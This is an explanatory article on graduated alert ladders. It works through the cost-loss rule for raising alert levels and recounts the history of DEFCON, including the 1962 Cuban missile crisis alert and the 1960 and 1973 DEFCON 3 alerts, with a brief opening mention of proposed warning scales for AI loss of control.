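# Graduated alert-level systems, from DEFCON to proposed warning scales for AI

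## What an alert ladder is and when raising the level pays

An alert ladder is an ordered set of levels, usually numbered or coloured, used to signal to many organisations at once that they should change how ready they are. The best-known ladder is DEFCON, the readiness scale of the United States armed forces. Wildfire services, nuclear power plants and counter-terrorism agencies use similar-looking scales, and there are proposals for one covering artificial intelligence (AI). An AI ladder would have to change the readiness of governments and frontier AI developers together. Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. One danger the ladder would track is loss of control, where people can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what an AI system does.

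Forecasters mostly prefer probabilities to levels because a probability carries more information. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, of the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, share that preference in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021), but they see a use for categories where a service needs simple messages or has to trigger clear actions. For example, someone has to decide whether a 30% probability is high enough to send out a fire crew.

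### The parts of a ladder

The US national wildfire preparedness levels are a typical alert ladder, running from 1, the lowest, to 5. According to the National Interagency Fire Center's *Fire Information*, the National Multi-Agency Coordination Group (NMAC), a committee of the wildland fire agencies, sets the level from Boise, Idaho. This makes NMAC the declaring authority, the body entitled to change the level. It bases the level on fuel and weather conditions, how much is burning, and how many crews and how much equipment are still available.

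Those are its indicators, the observable things that people take as evidence that a danger is growing or has arrived. A threshold is the value of an indicator, or the judged probability, at which the level should change. The wildfire thresholds are fairly loose. In the National Interagency Fire Center's *The Five Preparedness Levels*, level 2 applies when several regions have high to extreme fire danger and large fires are burning in at least one of them. NMAC has some room to judge how many regions count as "several".

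An alert level gets its force from the planned actions attached to it. In an appendix archived in 2009, NMAC paired each action with the official responsible for it. At level 2, for instance, the coordinator of the national dispatch centre had to ensure that NMAC was briefed every morning. As the level rises, more federal and state employees become available for fire duty. NMAC went to level 5 on 18 July 2024, after heavy fire activity that the Bureau of Land Management described in *National Preparedness Levels* (2024).

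Standing down means lowering the level and reversing the actions taken under it. It needs rules as much as raising the level does, because each extra day at a raised level costs money and ties up people who may be needed elsewhere.

An authority can err by raising the level when no dangerous event follows, which is a false alarm, or by leaving it low until one arrives, which is a missed warning.

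### Threat levels, readiness levels and severity scales

People often confuse alert ladders with several similar-looking scales. One of these is the threat level, which states how likely or near a danger is but doesn't by itself require anyone to act. For example, a hiker, a farmer and a fire chief can all read "high to extreme fire danger" and draw different conclusions without disobeying an order.

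A readiness level is a declared state that obliges organisations to take actions planned beforehand. Wildfire preparedness levels are an example. They depend on both the fire danger and the number of crews still free, so the level can rise because crews are short even when the danger hasn't changed.

A severity scale rates how bad an event is once it has happened. One example is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which appears in the news after reactor accidents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and a sister agency introduced it in 1990 to communicate promptly how much a reported event matters for safety, according to the US nuclear regulator's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*. Hong Kong Security Bureau's *What is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* lists levels 1 to 3 as incidents and 4 to 7, the highest,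 as accidents. According to the IAEA's *The INES Scale*, INES is not an emergency classification system and should not be used to decide on emergency response. That decision depends on the state of the plant, the weather, how many people live nearby and whether they can get out.

The number alone does not show which kind of scale it belongs to, and scales can differ even within one field. Fearnley and Beaven (2018), in *Volcano alert level systems*, point out that the American and New Zealand volcano levels describe only what the volcano is doing, while the Japanese ones specify danger areas and the extent of evacuation. An official who mistakes a threat level for a readiness level may wait for an order that nobody will give, and an official who waits for a severity rating will get it only after the event.

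### The cost-loss rule

Raising an alert level uses resources, and the danger may never come. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for deciding when it is worthwhile. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, traces the model behind the rule to Ångström's 1922 work.

Suppose a road authority can grit the roads tonight at a cost C, and will suffer a loss L if ice forms on untreated roads. Over many nights when the probability of ice is p, gritting costs C per night, while leaving the roads untreated costs an average of pL per night. So gritting is cheaper on average whenever p is greater than C/L.

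In this simple version the action averts the whole loss. Most protective measures avert only part of it, and if B stands for that part, the action pays when

p > C/B.

The ratio is often small. Richardson gathers estimates of 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards and 0.125 for winter road gritting, so an orchardist should act on a probability of a few percent. For evacuation it can be even lower. *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* uses a threshold of 0.00826 for the volcanic field at Auckland. With thresholds this low, most alarms can be false even when an authority makes every decision correctly.

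A ladder needs one more comparison. Suppose a partial alert costs C1 and averts B1, while a full alert costs C2 and averts B2. At probability p the partial alert gains pB1 − C1 on average, and the full alert gains pB2 − C2. The full alert is the better of the two when

p > (C2 − C1)/(B2 − B1).

When a cheaper alert level is available, a full alert is justified only if its extra protection over that level is worth the extra cost, not merely if it is better than doing nothing.

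### A worked example

The numbers here are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose a danger is real in 1% of weeks. A warning sign appears in 90% of the dangerous weeks and in 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 weeks, 10 are dangerous and 9 of those show the sign. Of the 990 harmless weeks, 49.5 show it too. The sign therefore appears in 58.5 weeks, of which 9 are dangerous, and the probability of danger given the sign is 9/58.5, or about 15.4%. (Statisticians call the 1% the prior and the 15.4% the posterior.)

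Let a partial alert cost 1 and avert 20, and a full alert cost 10 and avert 60, in whatever unit one likes.

| Probability of danger | Average gain, partial alert | Average gain, full alert | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −0.4 | −8.2 | No alert |
| 15.4% | +2.1 | −0.8 | Partial |
| 20% | +3.0 | +2.0 | Partial |
| 30% | +5.0 | +8.0 | Full |

An authority that can choose only between no alert and a full alert needs a probability of at least 10/60, or 16.7%, to justify acting. The sign raises the probability to only 15.4%, so this authority does nothing. An authority with a ladder calls a partial alert at 1/20, or 5%, and a full one at 9/40, or 22.5%, so it responds to the sign with a partial alert. Over the 1,000 weeks, its 58.5 partial alerts cost 58.5 and avert losses of 180, a net gain of 121.5. Full alerts on the same sign would have cost 585 and averted 540, a net loss of 45.

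*The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) provides a second way to reach the same answer. Stephenson divides a warning's hit rate by its false alarm rate, here 90/5 = 18, and compares the result with a minimum that depends on the cost-loss ratio and on how rare the event is. The sign's ratio of 18 is well above the minimum of 5.2 for the partial alert, but just below the minimum of 19.8 for a switch with only the full alert.

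The ladder also lets the authority adjust the level as evidence arrives. If a second, independent sign of the same quality appears, the probability rises to about 77% and a full alert is well worth raising. If the authority looks for that second sign and does not find it, the probability drops to 1.9%, below the 5% threshold, and the authority should stand down.

About 85% of the partial alerts in this example are false alarms, and the policy is still right. That makes the share of false alarms a poor way to judge a ladder. Taggart and colleagues describe a real target of this sort: the Australian bureau wants its fire weather warnings to catch at least 70% of events, with false alarms making up no more than 40% of warnings. They show that a forecaster who has caught plenty of events by late in the year but has too many false alarms would do best, by that target, to warn only when the event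 is nearly certain. (False alarms may also wear down the public's response, a cost that belongs in C.)

A middle level is useful only if its cost is low relative to the protection it gives. If the partial alert cost 5 instead of 1, it would need a probability of 25% to beat doing nothing, and at that probability the full alert is already better, so the authority would never have a reason to use the partial one.

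Rarity is the harder problem. If the danger is real in only 0.1% of weeks, the same sign, which still appears in nine out of ten dangerous weeks, raises the probability to 1.8%, and even the partial alert is not worth raising. For a danger nobody has seen before, the prior is a matter of judgement. People whose priors differ by a factor of ten can look at the same evidence, each reason correctly from their own prior, and reach opposite conclusions about the level.

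The levels in this example rise as one event becomes more likely, whereas the tiers Taggart and colleagues describe rise with the severity of the event. In their marine example, strong wind, gale and storm warnings start at 25, 34 and 48 knots, and the forecaster issues the highest warning for which the probability of reaching that wind speed passes a single fixed value. Each higher tier adds a further protective action. They advise public services against changing the required probability from tier to tier. A designer can build a ladder on either principle, but if the designer mixes them without telling people, they cannot know whether a higher level means a worse event or a more likely one.

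### What the rule leaves out

The rule minimises the average loss over many occasions, but an authority may care more about avoiding one ruinous loss. Stephenson gives an example with a month of daily forecasts and an event that occurs once a month on average. The average loss is lowest when warnings go out on 8% of the harmless days. Keeping extreme losses as small as possible means warning on 23% of those days, which is nearly three times as many false alarms.

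The rule is also meant for a single decision-maker, but an alert ladder serves many. Richardson advises each user to act when the probability passes that user's own cost-loss ratio, and stresses that nobody can choose a suitable threshold without knowing that ratio. Taggart and colleagues concede that no single service can maximise everyone's benefit when users differ. Taken alone, this is a reason to publish the probability instead of an alert level and let the orchardist and the road authority each decide.

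The best remaining argument for a shared level is that some protection works only if several organisations act together. Suppose six organisations share the cost and benefit of the partial alert equally, but the alert averts nothing unless all six take part. Each must now multiply the 15.4% by the chance that the other five will take part, and joining is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds 32.5%. If each of the five is 80% likely to take part, independently of the rest, all five do so 33% of the time, which is barely enough. With a seventh organisation, the chance that all the others take part falls to 26%, so each has good reason not to join, although all would gain if all joined. A declared level that everybody has promised in advance to follow can solve this problem without adding any information about the danger. Whether the promise holds is a practical matter, and Fearnley and Beaven,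 drawing on work on tsunami warnings, stress how much repeated coordination between agencies, officials and citizens lies behind a warning that looks simple.

The rule also treats the probability as fixed whatever the user does. That is reasonable for ice on the road, because gritting crews don't affect whether it forms. But an alert against an adversary can change the probability, because the adversary may see it and take it for preparation to attack. Suppose the total loss in the worked example is 100, of which the partial alert averts 20. If calling the alert raises the probability of the event by more than 2.6 percentage points, from 15.4% to above 18%, the alert does more harm than good. The alert could also deter the adversary and lower the probability, in which case the simple rule undervalues it. The declaring authority has to guess which effect the alert will have before raising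 the level.

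## DEFCON and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962

DEFCON, short for Defense Readiness Condition, is a scale of military readiness that runs from 5, for normal peacetime conditions, to 1, for maximum readiness. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, introduced it in 1959. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and long-range missiles, went to DEFCON 2, the only time any US force did so during the Cold War.

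### Why the Joint Chiefs wanted one scale

Before November 1959, readiness conditions varied between US commands. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, noted in its history for the second half of that year that so many separate directives could have caused great confusion in an emergency. Smithsonian Magazine mentions that communication mix-ups had already occurred during a joint air-defence exercise called Top Hand. The Joint Chiefs approved a common scale on 25 August 1959, and it took effect on 1 November. They wanted to give the commands below them timely, accurate and clear direction, according to a memo quoted in The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025).

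The purpose was to ensure that a bomber base in Kansas and a fighter base in Alaska would now understand the same order in the same way.

Because NORAD also answered to Canada, the Joint Chiefs let it keep its old alert scale for the time being and translate between that scale and the DEFCON levels. The old scale's Normal Readiness state covered both DEFCON 5 and DEFCON 4. NORAD split the Increased Readiness state into four lettered conditions, two for DEFCON 3 and two for DEFCON 2. In January 1960, NORAD proposed replacing its old scale with the DEFCON levels.

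A shared scale also left local details unsettled. SAC and NORAD aircraft used some of the same runways, and in June 1959 General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, asked NORAD to help prevent conflicts over which aircraft would take off first. NORAD found written agreements at some bases, verbal ones at others and none at the rest. Some agreements favoured SAC's aircraft and others favoured NORAD's.

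### What the five levels mean

The fullest public description of the actions for each level is a checklist that one SAC unit, the 55th Strategic Reconnaissance Wing in Kansas, used in September 1964. The National Security Archive, a research institute that gets government records declassified, published the checklist with a commentary, *How the Strategic Air Command Would Go to Nuclear War* (2019). The exercise names in the table come from NORAD's history.

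| Level | Exercise name | What SAC units did, under the 1964 checklist |
|---|---|---|
| DEFCON 5 | Fade Out | Normal peacetime work |
| DEFCON 4 | Double Take | More intelligence work and tighter security |
| DEFCON 3 | Round House | Battle staffs assembled and got dispersal plans ready; aircraft stayed within four hours' flying of base; crews worked round the clock to put more missiles on alert |
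| DEFCON 2 | Fast Pace | Crews readied every bomber and missile; everyone returned from leave; most other flying stopped |
| DEFCON 1 | Cocked Pistol | Bomber crews waited in their aircraft and missile crews at their consoles, ready to launch |

According to the online *Encyclopedia of WW3*, the separate exercise names keep people from mistaking an exercise for a real alert, or the reverse.

Each alert level stands for a long list of actions written in advance, so that nobody has to draft instructions during a crisis. At DEFCON 2, a SAC base had to confine the first-wave crews to base, hand out folders with their routes and targets, and cut all but essential communications at the missile sites. The Joint Chiefs also kept central lists. According to a letter from the Department of Defense (1959), they replaced two older checklists with a new Emergency Actions File a month after DEFCON came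 into force.

No DEFCON level, not even DEFCON 1, is an order to attack. SAC used separate coded messages to launch its bombers. The bombers then flew only as far as a set point, where they circled until a further message sent them on to their targets. SAC called this positive control.

The president and the secretary of defense are at the top of the chain of command, and the Joint Chiefs pass their orders down to the commands. In practice, different people have made the decision to raise the alert level. Burr and Kimball (2022), in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, report that Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates ordered DEFCON 3 in 1960, and that Henry Kissinger and the National Security Council did so in 1973 without President Nixon taking part. NORAD needed agreement between Canada and the United States. Under an October 1959 deal, the two countries' chiefs of staff had to consult their governments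 before any change of readiness that had overriding political significance, and had to agree on whether to tell the public.

Raising the DEFCON level for one command does not raise it for the others, and this flexibility became important in 1962. SAC's everyday level was DEFCON 4 for years.

### The alert of October 1962

In mid-October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October.

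That same day General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff and a former head of SAC, sent a list of proposals to General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. LeMay wanted DEFCON 3 for US forces worldwide, some nuclear bombers in the air at all times, the dispersal of B-47 bombers and air defence forces to other bases, and a "maximum readiness posture" for SAC. He presented these steps as a way to deter Soviet military action. The National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* includes the memo with Taylor's marks. Taylor wrote "OK" next to every item except the request for SAC to reach maximum readiness by noon on 23 October. He wrote that this should happen when the blockade took effect, a day later.

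On 23 October the Joint Chiefs ordered SAC to start readying its forces at 1400 hours the next day, and made clear that the order applied to SAC alone. From 24 October, then, SAC stood at DEFCON 2 while the general alert was at DEFCON 3. (One account, Burr's *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis*, has SAC at DEFCON 2 within hours of Kennedy's speech on the 22nd, but Taylor's note and the Joint Chiefs' order both point to the 24th.)

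According to SAC's own history, as summarised by Burr, SAC had 1,436 bombers, 145 missiles and about 2,900 nuclear weapons ready to strike Soviet targets. Most of the bombers waited on the ground, but 65 were in the air with nuclear weapons at any given time. The missiles were mostly liquid-fuelled Atlas and Titan missiles. SAC had only a handful of the new solid-fuelled Minuteman missiles, and civilian contractors had to stay at the sites to keep them on alert.

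SAC also spread out its B-47 bombers so that a surprise attack would hit fewer of them. Some went to civilian airports, and History in Pieces' *Strategic Air Command* includes film of B-47s parked at Memphis. B-47s already in Britain, Spain, Morocco and Guam went on alert there, according to the National Security Archive's *Secrets of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2016).

On 24 October Power broadcast an unencrypted alert message to his forces. *SAC Orders Alert to DEFCON-2* (2015), a post on the history blog JFK+50, says it went out on open radio channels, where Soviet listeners could have followed it. There was a case for broadcasting openly, because an alert cannot deter an adversary who does not notice it. But a general who decides on his own what the adversary will overhear takes over part of the president's diplomacy.

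General Lauris Norstad, the American who commanded NATO's forces in Europe, was more cautious and did not put those forces on a matching alert. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, supported him and worried that mobilising could itself help bring on a war. The two sides' armies stood closest together in Europe, so a general alert there would have been the easiest to mistake for preparation to attack. Because commands could be at different alert levels, Norstad could hold back without stopping SAC's alert.

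Lowering the alert level took much longer than raising it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles, but a dispute over Soviet bombers in Cuba continued. According to *Cuban Missile Crisis Nuclear Order of Battle* (Norris, 2012), SAC stayed at DEFCON 2 until 21 November and returned to DEFCON 4 on 27 November. SAC spent four weeks at DEFCON 2, more than three of them after the settlement.

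The Pentagon's comptroller later gave a preliminary estimate that the whole crisis had cost at least $165 million, or about $1.43 billion in 2013 dollars. Holding passenger ships in port for a possible invasion cost $10,000 per ship per day. The long alert also interfered with training. In early November the Joint Staff, the Joint Chiefs' planning staff, saw a need for large exercises to prepare for an invasion of Cuba, but advised against holding them because Air Force units could not take part without relaxing their alert.

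### What the alert made more dangerous

A higher alert level changes which weapons forces may handle and where. According to NORAD's records, a 1959 agreement with Canada allowed American interceptors, the fighters that defend against bombers, to carry nuclear air-to-air weapons over Canadian territory only after NORAD's commander had declared a high enough state of readiness. In December 1959 the Joint Chiefs gave similar permission for flights in Alaska at increased readiness.

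The American political scientist Scott Sagan searched declassified records and interviewed veterans for *The Limits of Safety* (1993) to find accidents and near-accidents in the US nuclear forces. Several of his most alarming cases come from October 1962.

A bear caused one false alarm during the crisis. A guard at a military base in Minnesota saw it climbing the fence, took it for a saboteur, fired at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which was connected to other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm for nuclear war sounded instead. SOFREP's *That Time When a Black Bear Almost Triggered WWIII* explains that the Air Force had rushed Volk Field, a small base, into service for F-106 interceptors because of the crisis. NTI's *When a Bear Almost Set off WWIII* describes pilots boarding aircraft with live nuclear weapons. According to *How One Black Bear Almost Set Off World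 War III*, the pilots were starting their engines when an officer drove a truck into their path.

The alert contributed to this. It had put the interceptors at an unfamiliar base with an alarm that nobody had tested properly, and it made the false signal easier to believe. Sagan reports that the pilots had heard there would be no practice drills at DEFCON 3, so when the klaxon sounded they had good reason to think that a war had started, whereas in an ordinary week they might have assumed it was a drill.

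Another near-accident took place at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. When the alert began, an Atlas missile there was ready for a test flight already scheduled for later that week. Crews were fitting nuclear warheads to the missiles at neighbouring launch sites, but the test missile kept its dummy warhead, and the base launched it as planned at 4 a.m. on 26 October. Michael Krepon's Arms Control Wonk post *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) quotes Sagan's account, in which senior leaders in Washington were watching the Soviet missiles in Cuba closely and did not know that an American one had just taken off. Krepon suggests that the base commander may not have made the connection, or may have wanted to send Moscow a message. He adds that the Soviet Union fortunately had no early-warning satellite in 1962.

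The next day a U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, got lost near the North Pole and flew into Soviet airspace. It was on a routine flight to collect air samples from nuclear tests. Soviet fighters went up to intercept it, and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect it. Sagan found that, because of DEFCON 3, the American fighters were carrying nuclear missiles instead of their usual ones. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy on 28 October that Soviet forces could easily have taken the stray plane for a nuclear bomber. Burr thinks the flight had significant implications for the crisis, but SAC's historians did not cover it in the account he describes.

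The missile test and the U-2 flight were both ordinary peacetime activities that went ahead because nobody cancelled them. Raising the alert level had triggered many new tasks, but it had not made anyone review the existing schedule and consider how each activity would look from Moscow. An alert system needs to specify which activities to stop as well as which to start. SAC's 1964 checklist did stop most flying at DEFCON 2, but it exempted test aircraft.

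### Did the alert make war less likely?

Sagan used these cases to compare two theories about organisations that handle dangerous technology. According to high reliability theory, such an organisation can avoid nearly all accidents if its leaders put safety first, build in backups, train constantly and learn from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed the rival view, normal accident theory. He argued that in some systems the parts interact in ways no one foresaw and trouble spreads faster than people can stop it, so serious accidents are bound to happen eventually, however hard people try to prevent them. Sagan concluded that the history of US nuclear forces fitted Perrow's theory better.

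He was especially doubtful about backups, and the Volk Field case shows why. As a safety measure, the Air Force had linked the sabotage alarms so that an attack on one base would alert the others. That link carried a false alarm from Minnesota to Volk Field in Wisconsin, where there were nuclear weapons on the runway.

SAC kept thousands of nuclear weapons ready for four weeks without an accidental launch or detonation. People noticed the error at Volk Field within minutes, and the lost U-2 returned safely. Under positive control, a bomber crew that took off on a false alarm would still have needed another message before it could attack.

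This record is only partly reassuring. Positive control applied to SAC's bombers but not to the interceptors at Volk Field. An officer in a truck stopped those planes. A single safe alert is also weak evidence about the odds of accidental war. An alert with a one in ten chance of accidentally starting a nuclear war would still end safely nine times out of ten, and people would remember it as well managed. The alert also created many opportunities for an accident. If SAC kept 65 bombers in the air for all 28 days, its crews flew nearly 44,000 hours with nuclear weapons on board. SAC continued airborne alert flights until a B-52 carrying nuclear bombs crashed in Greenland in January 1968.

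Defenders of the alert can accept all this and still argue that the risk was worth taking. Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles today, credits SAC with helping to keep the crisis from escalating. The alert raised the chance of accidental war, so it was worth the risk only if it lowered the chance of a deliberate Soviet attack by more.

There is some evidence that a deliberate attack was already unlikely. On 17 October, a week before DEFCON 2, an advisory group to the Joint Chiefs judged that the Soviet Union would not start a general war to defend Cuba. If it was right, there was little left for the alert to deter. However, one of the group's reasons was that the Soviets could not carry out a successful surprise attack, and that depended partly on how many American bombers could survive one. Dispersing the bombers and keeping some in the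 air helped to keep that true. This is a good argument for a higher alert level than usual, but a weaker one for the last step to DEFCON 2, because LeMay's list already included dispersal, airborne bombers and a worldwide DEFCON 3. The available records do not settle how much more protection SAC got from readying everything else.

Burr and Kimball argue that neither leader wanted war, and that fear of a miscalculation or an accident pushed both towards a settlement. On their reading, the DEFCON level symbolised the risk of continuing the confrontation. If so, the alert worked partly because it was dangerous, and a perfectly safe alert would have put less pressure on Moscow. The danger also put pressure on Washington.

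This only works if leaders roughly understand the risks they are taking, and in 1962 they did not. Kennedy's advisers did not know about the Atlas launch, and no one in Washington knew that the Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes. On 27 October the captain of one submarine, B-59, nearly fired his nuclear torpedo because he mistook the US Navy's practice depth charges for an attack. Glaeser, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, argues that moving military units from peacetime routine to crisis deployment quickly caused command and control problems for both Kennedy and Khrushchev, while each believed that the other still controlled his own side. A leader who believes this will tend to read a stray plane or an unexpected missile launch as a deliberate move.

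## The DEFCON 3 alerts of 1960 and 1973

According to Smithsonian Magazine, US forces have raised their DEFCON level worldwide only four times, in May 1960, during the Cuban missile crisis, in October 1973, and in the days after the September 11 attacks of 2001. The 1960 and 1973 alerts both went to DEFCON 3, and both went partly wrong. In 1960 the secretary of defense asked for a quiet check on military communications, but the request led to a worldwide alert that was reported in the newspapers. In 1973 a handful of officials raised the level to warn off the Soviet Union, hoping that the American public would not notice. The news was on the radio by morning, and the Soviet leaders could not tell what the alert was for.

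### What Gates asked for in May 1960

On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, two weeks before President Eisenhower was to meet Nikita Khrushchev and the British and French leaders in Paris. Khrushchev broke off the summit over the incident, according to CQ Almanac's *U-2 Incident Wrecks Paris Summit Meeting* (1960). Thomas Gates, the secretary of defense, was also in Paris. By the night of Sunday 15 May he knew roughly what Khrushchev would announce the next morning, and he thought Khrushchev meant to wreck the meeting.

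Gates told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 2 June that he had then sent a message, at about midnight, Paris time, asking for "a quiet increase in command readiness", especially in communications, and without public notice if possible (*Hearing Regarding Summit Conference of May, 1960 and Incidents Relating Thereto*, 1960). The president, the secretary of state and Gates himself were all abroad, so he wanted to be sure that orders from Paris would get through. He also wanted the senior commanders to be more watchful and ready to move promptly to a higher state of readiness if things got worse. He did not intend any forces to move. He had no information that Soviet forces were mobilising, and he did not expect a surprise attack.

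The Joint Chiefs of Staff then issued instructions to the commands, and the DEFCON level went from 4 to 3, according to Burr and Kimball. The scale was just over six months old, and *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (National Security Archive, 2021) describes this as its first use.

Gates admitted to the senators that some commands had gone further than he expected. In one or two places, officers took the Joint Chiefs' order to mean they should put a couple more aircraft on alert, and called in pilots who were at home or off duty. The public heard about something much bigger than a communications check. A newspaper of 4 June, kept in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, reported that Gates had ordered a "world-wide military alert" from Paris. Even a friendly senator, Bourke Hickenlooper, praised him for a worldwide air alert, and Gates had to tell him that it had not been an air alert.

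Gates had wanted a check on communications. He told the committee that US forces are always on some degree of alert, and that he had merely raised it a little. But the smallest step up from DEFCON 4 is DEFCON 3, and a commander who receives a new level cannot tell how little the sender had in mind. He has only the list of actions that goes with that level, so an officer who called in pilots because of such an order was hardly overreacting.

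Gates could have achieved most of what he wanted without changing the alert level, by having the Joint Chiefs run a communications exercise and send senior commanders a private note about the summit. The armed forces started another communications exercise the night before he testified. The Joint Chiefs, however, responded to the episode by recommending that such alerts be held more often and without notice. More practice would make a rise in the level less startling, but it would also make a real one easier to mistake for a drill.

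Accounts differ on how worried Washington was. Burr and Kimball report that top officials feared a Soviet move against the United States or its European allies, whereas Gates played this down. He was testifying in response to public criticism, so he had a reason to make the order sound minor. He was not entirely consistent either. Although he had wanted to keep the order from the public, he agreed when Hickenlooper suggested that the alert had been a useful show of strength and a reassurance to allies.

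### The night of 24 October 1973

In 1973 officials intended the higher alert level as a message from the start. Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel on 6 October. The Soviet Union was supplying the Arab armies, and the United States was supplying Israel. Henry Kissinger, then both secretary of state and national security adviser, agreed with Moscow on a cease-fire, which the UN Security Council adopted on 22 October. But the fighting continued, and Israeli forces closed in on Egypt's Third Army, about 20,000 soldiers on the east bank of the Suez Canal.

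Kissinger was partly responsible for this. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Kissinger Gave Green Light for Israeli Offensive Violating 1973 Cease-Fire* (2003) show that he had secretly let the Israelis know they could keep fighting past the deadline. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, suspected as much, according to *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history by the OSD Historical Office.

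At 9:35 p.m. on 24 October the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, telephoned Kissinger and read him a letter from Brezhnev to President Nixon. In the letter, *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973), Brezhnev proposed that the two countries send troops to Egypt together to enforce the cease-fire. He wrote that if the United States would not, the Soviet Union would have to "consider the question of taking appropriate steps unilaterally".

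Taken literally, this committed Brezhnev only to considering unspecified steps. Kissinger took it as a threat to send Soviet troops unilaterally, and he had some military evidence for this. Seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert. The Soviet airlift to the Arab armies had suddenly stopped, which could mean that Moscow was freeing its transport planes to carry soldiers.

Nixon took no part in the discussion that followed. The Watergate scandal was close to ending his presidency, and Kissinger had found him extremely agitated when they spoke earlier that evening. Kissinger asked Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff, whether to wake the president, and Haig told him not to. But Haig insisted on holding the meeting at the White House instead of the State Department. At the White House, Kissinger could act as national security adviser, and so more plausibly on behalf of the sleeping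 president.

The meeting began in the Situation Room at about 10:40 p.m. with seven officials, none of them elected. The vice president had resigned two weeks earlier, and Congress had not yet confirmed his successor. At 11:41 p.m. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger had Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, order US nuclear and conventional commands worldwide to DEFCON 3. SAC readied a strike force of more than a thousand aircraft, and the armed forces cancelled leave and training.

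The group then worried that Moscow might not notice the change in alert level in time, so just after midnight it added moves that would be harder to miss. It sent the aircraft carrier *John F. Kennedy* into the Mediterranean and a second carrier to join a third south of Crete. It also recalled 75 B-52 bombers from Guam and told the 82nd Airborne Division to prepare for possible deployment.

Nixon told reporters on 26 October that he had ordered the alert himself, shortly after midnight. In his memoirs, which the Nixon Foundation (2014) quotes, he recalled telling Haig that words were not enough and that the situation called for "even the shock of a military alert". Schlesinger, too, remembered Haig leaving the meeting from time to time and returning with the president's decisions. The OSD Historical Office thinks that either Haig was pretending to consult Nixon or Schlesinger misremembered,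 and dates Nixon's approval to the following morning. In a telephone call at 10:20 p.m., Kissinger told Haig that Nixon "would just start charging around" if they brought him in before they had analysed the letter, which supports the Office's account.

Kissinger wanted to keep the alert quiet at home, and Moorer assured him it could be done. Schlesinger recalled looking at Moorer "in amazement". The order put a couple of million people on higher alert, and many in the air defence forces were reservists, whose families would answer the phone and hear that the reservists had to report to base. Kissinger slept for three hours, then heard on the radio that news of the alert had spread around the world.

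Washington consulted only Britain before the 1973 alert, and the other NATO governments were furious. They had good reason, since some of the bases on alert were in Europe and an accidental war would have reached their countries too.

The Security Council adopted a new resolution on 25 October, calling for a lasting cease-fire and sending UN observers and peacekeepers. Schlesinger asked Kissinger whether he should now lower the DEFCON level. Kissinger told him to wait until midnight, because lowering it immediately after the vote would make the alert look like a "pressure play". Schlesinger agreed.

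### What Moscow made of the alert

The Soviet Union detected the alert at once, so the extra moves were probably unnecessary to get its attention. Getting it to understand the alert was harder. The American reply to Brezhnev, which Kissinger's group had drafted under Nixon's name, went out only at 5:40 a.m., six hours after the order to go to DEFCON 3. Until then, anyone in Moscow or at the Soviet embassy had to guess what the alert meant.

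Dobrynin (1973), in *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft*, wrote that he first heard of the 1973 alert on the radio, with no reason given. He concluded that the White House was trying to draw attention away from Israel's violations and from Watergate. American reporters enraged Kissinger by raising much the same suspicion at his press conference that day. Kissinger's group also wrongly assumed that Brezhnev was taking advantage of a president crippled by Watergate. According to the OSD Historical Office, the Kremlin had only a dim idea of what the scandal was doing to the American leadership.

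The Soviet Union sent no troops, and Kissinger told Schlesinger that day that he thought the alert had been successful. Schlesinger later described it as a way of telling Moscow "don't you dare do anything". Their belief that the alert had deterred Moscow was reasonable given what they knew, since they had a threatening letter and evidence that airborne divisions were standing ready.

According to the OSD Historical Office, Brezhnev himself added the threat of unilateral action to the letter as a bluff to push Washington into enforcing the cease-fire, and his government had no serious plans to intervene. Russia Matters' *Brezhnev and Nixon* summarises an article that reaches a similar conclusion from new evidence, and puts Soviet behaviour down to "bad crisis management". If this is right, the alert did not prevent a Soviet intervention, because Brezhnev was not going to intervene.

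The timing does not help to settle the matter, because the alert, a lull in the fighting and a UN vote came too close together for anyone to cleanly separate their effects. By the morning of 25 October the fighting near Suez had apparently died down, according to the CIA's *DCI Briefing for 25 October WSAG Meeting* (1973). That would have weakened Brezhnev's reason for sending troops, whatever the American alert level. But Brezhnev did not accept that the fighting had stopped. In his reply to Nixon, copied out in Dobrynin's *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger* (1973), he complained of Israeli bombing and continued fighting in Suez. The UN vote the same day still gave both governments a way out.

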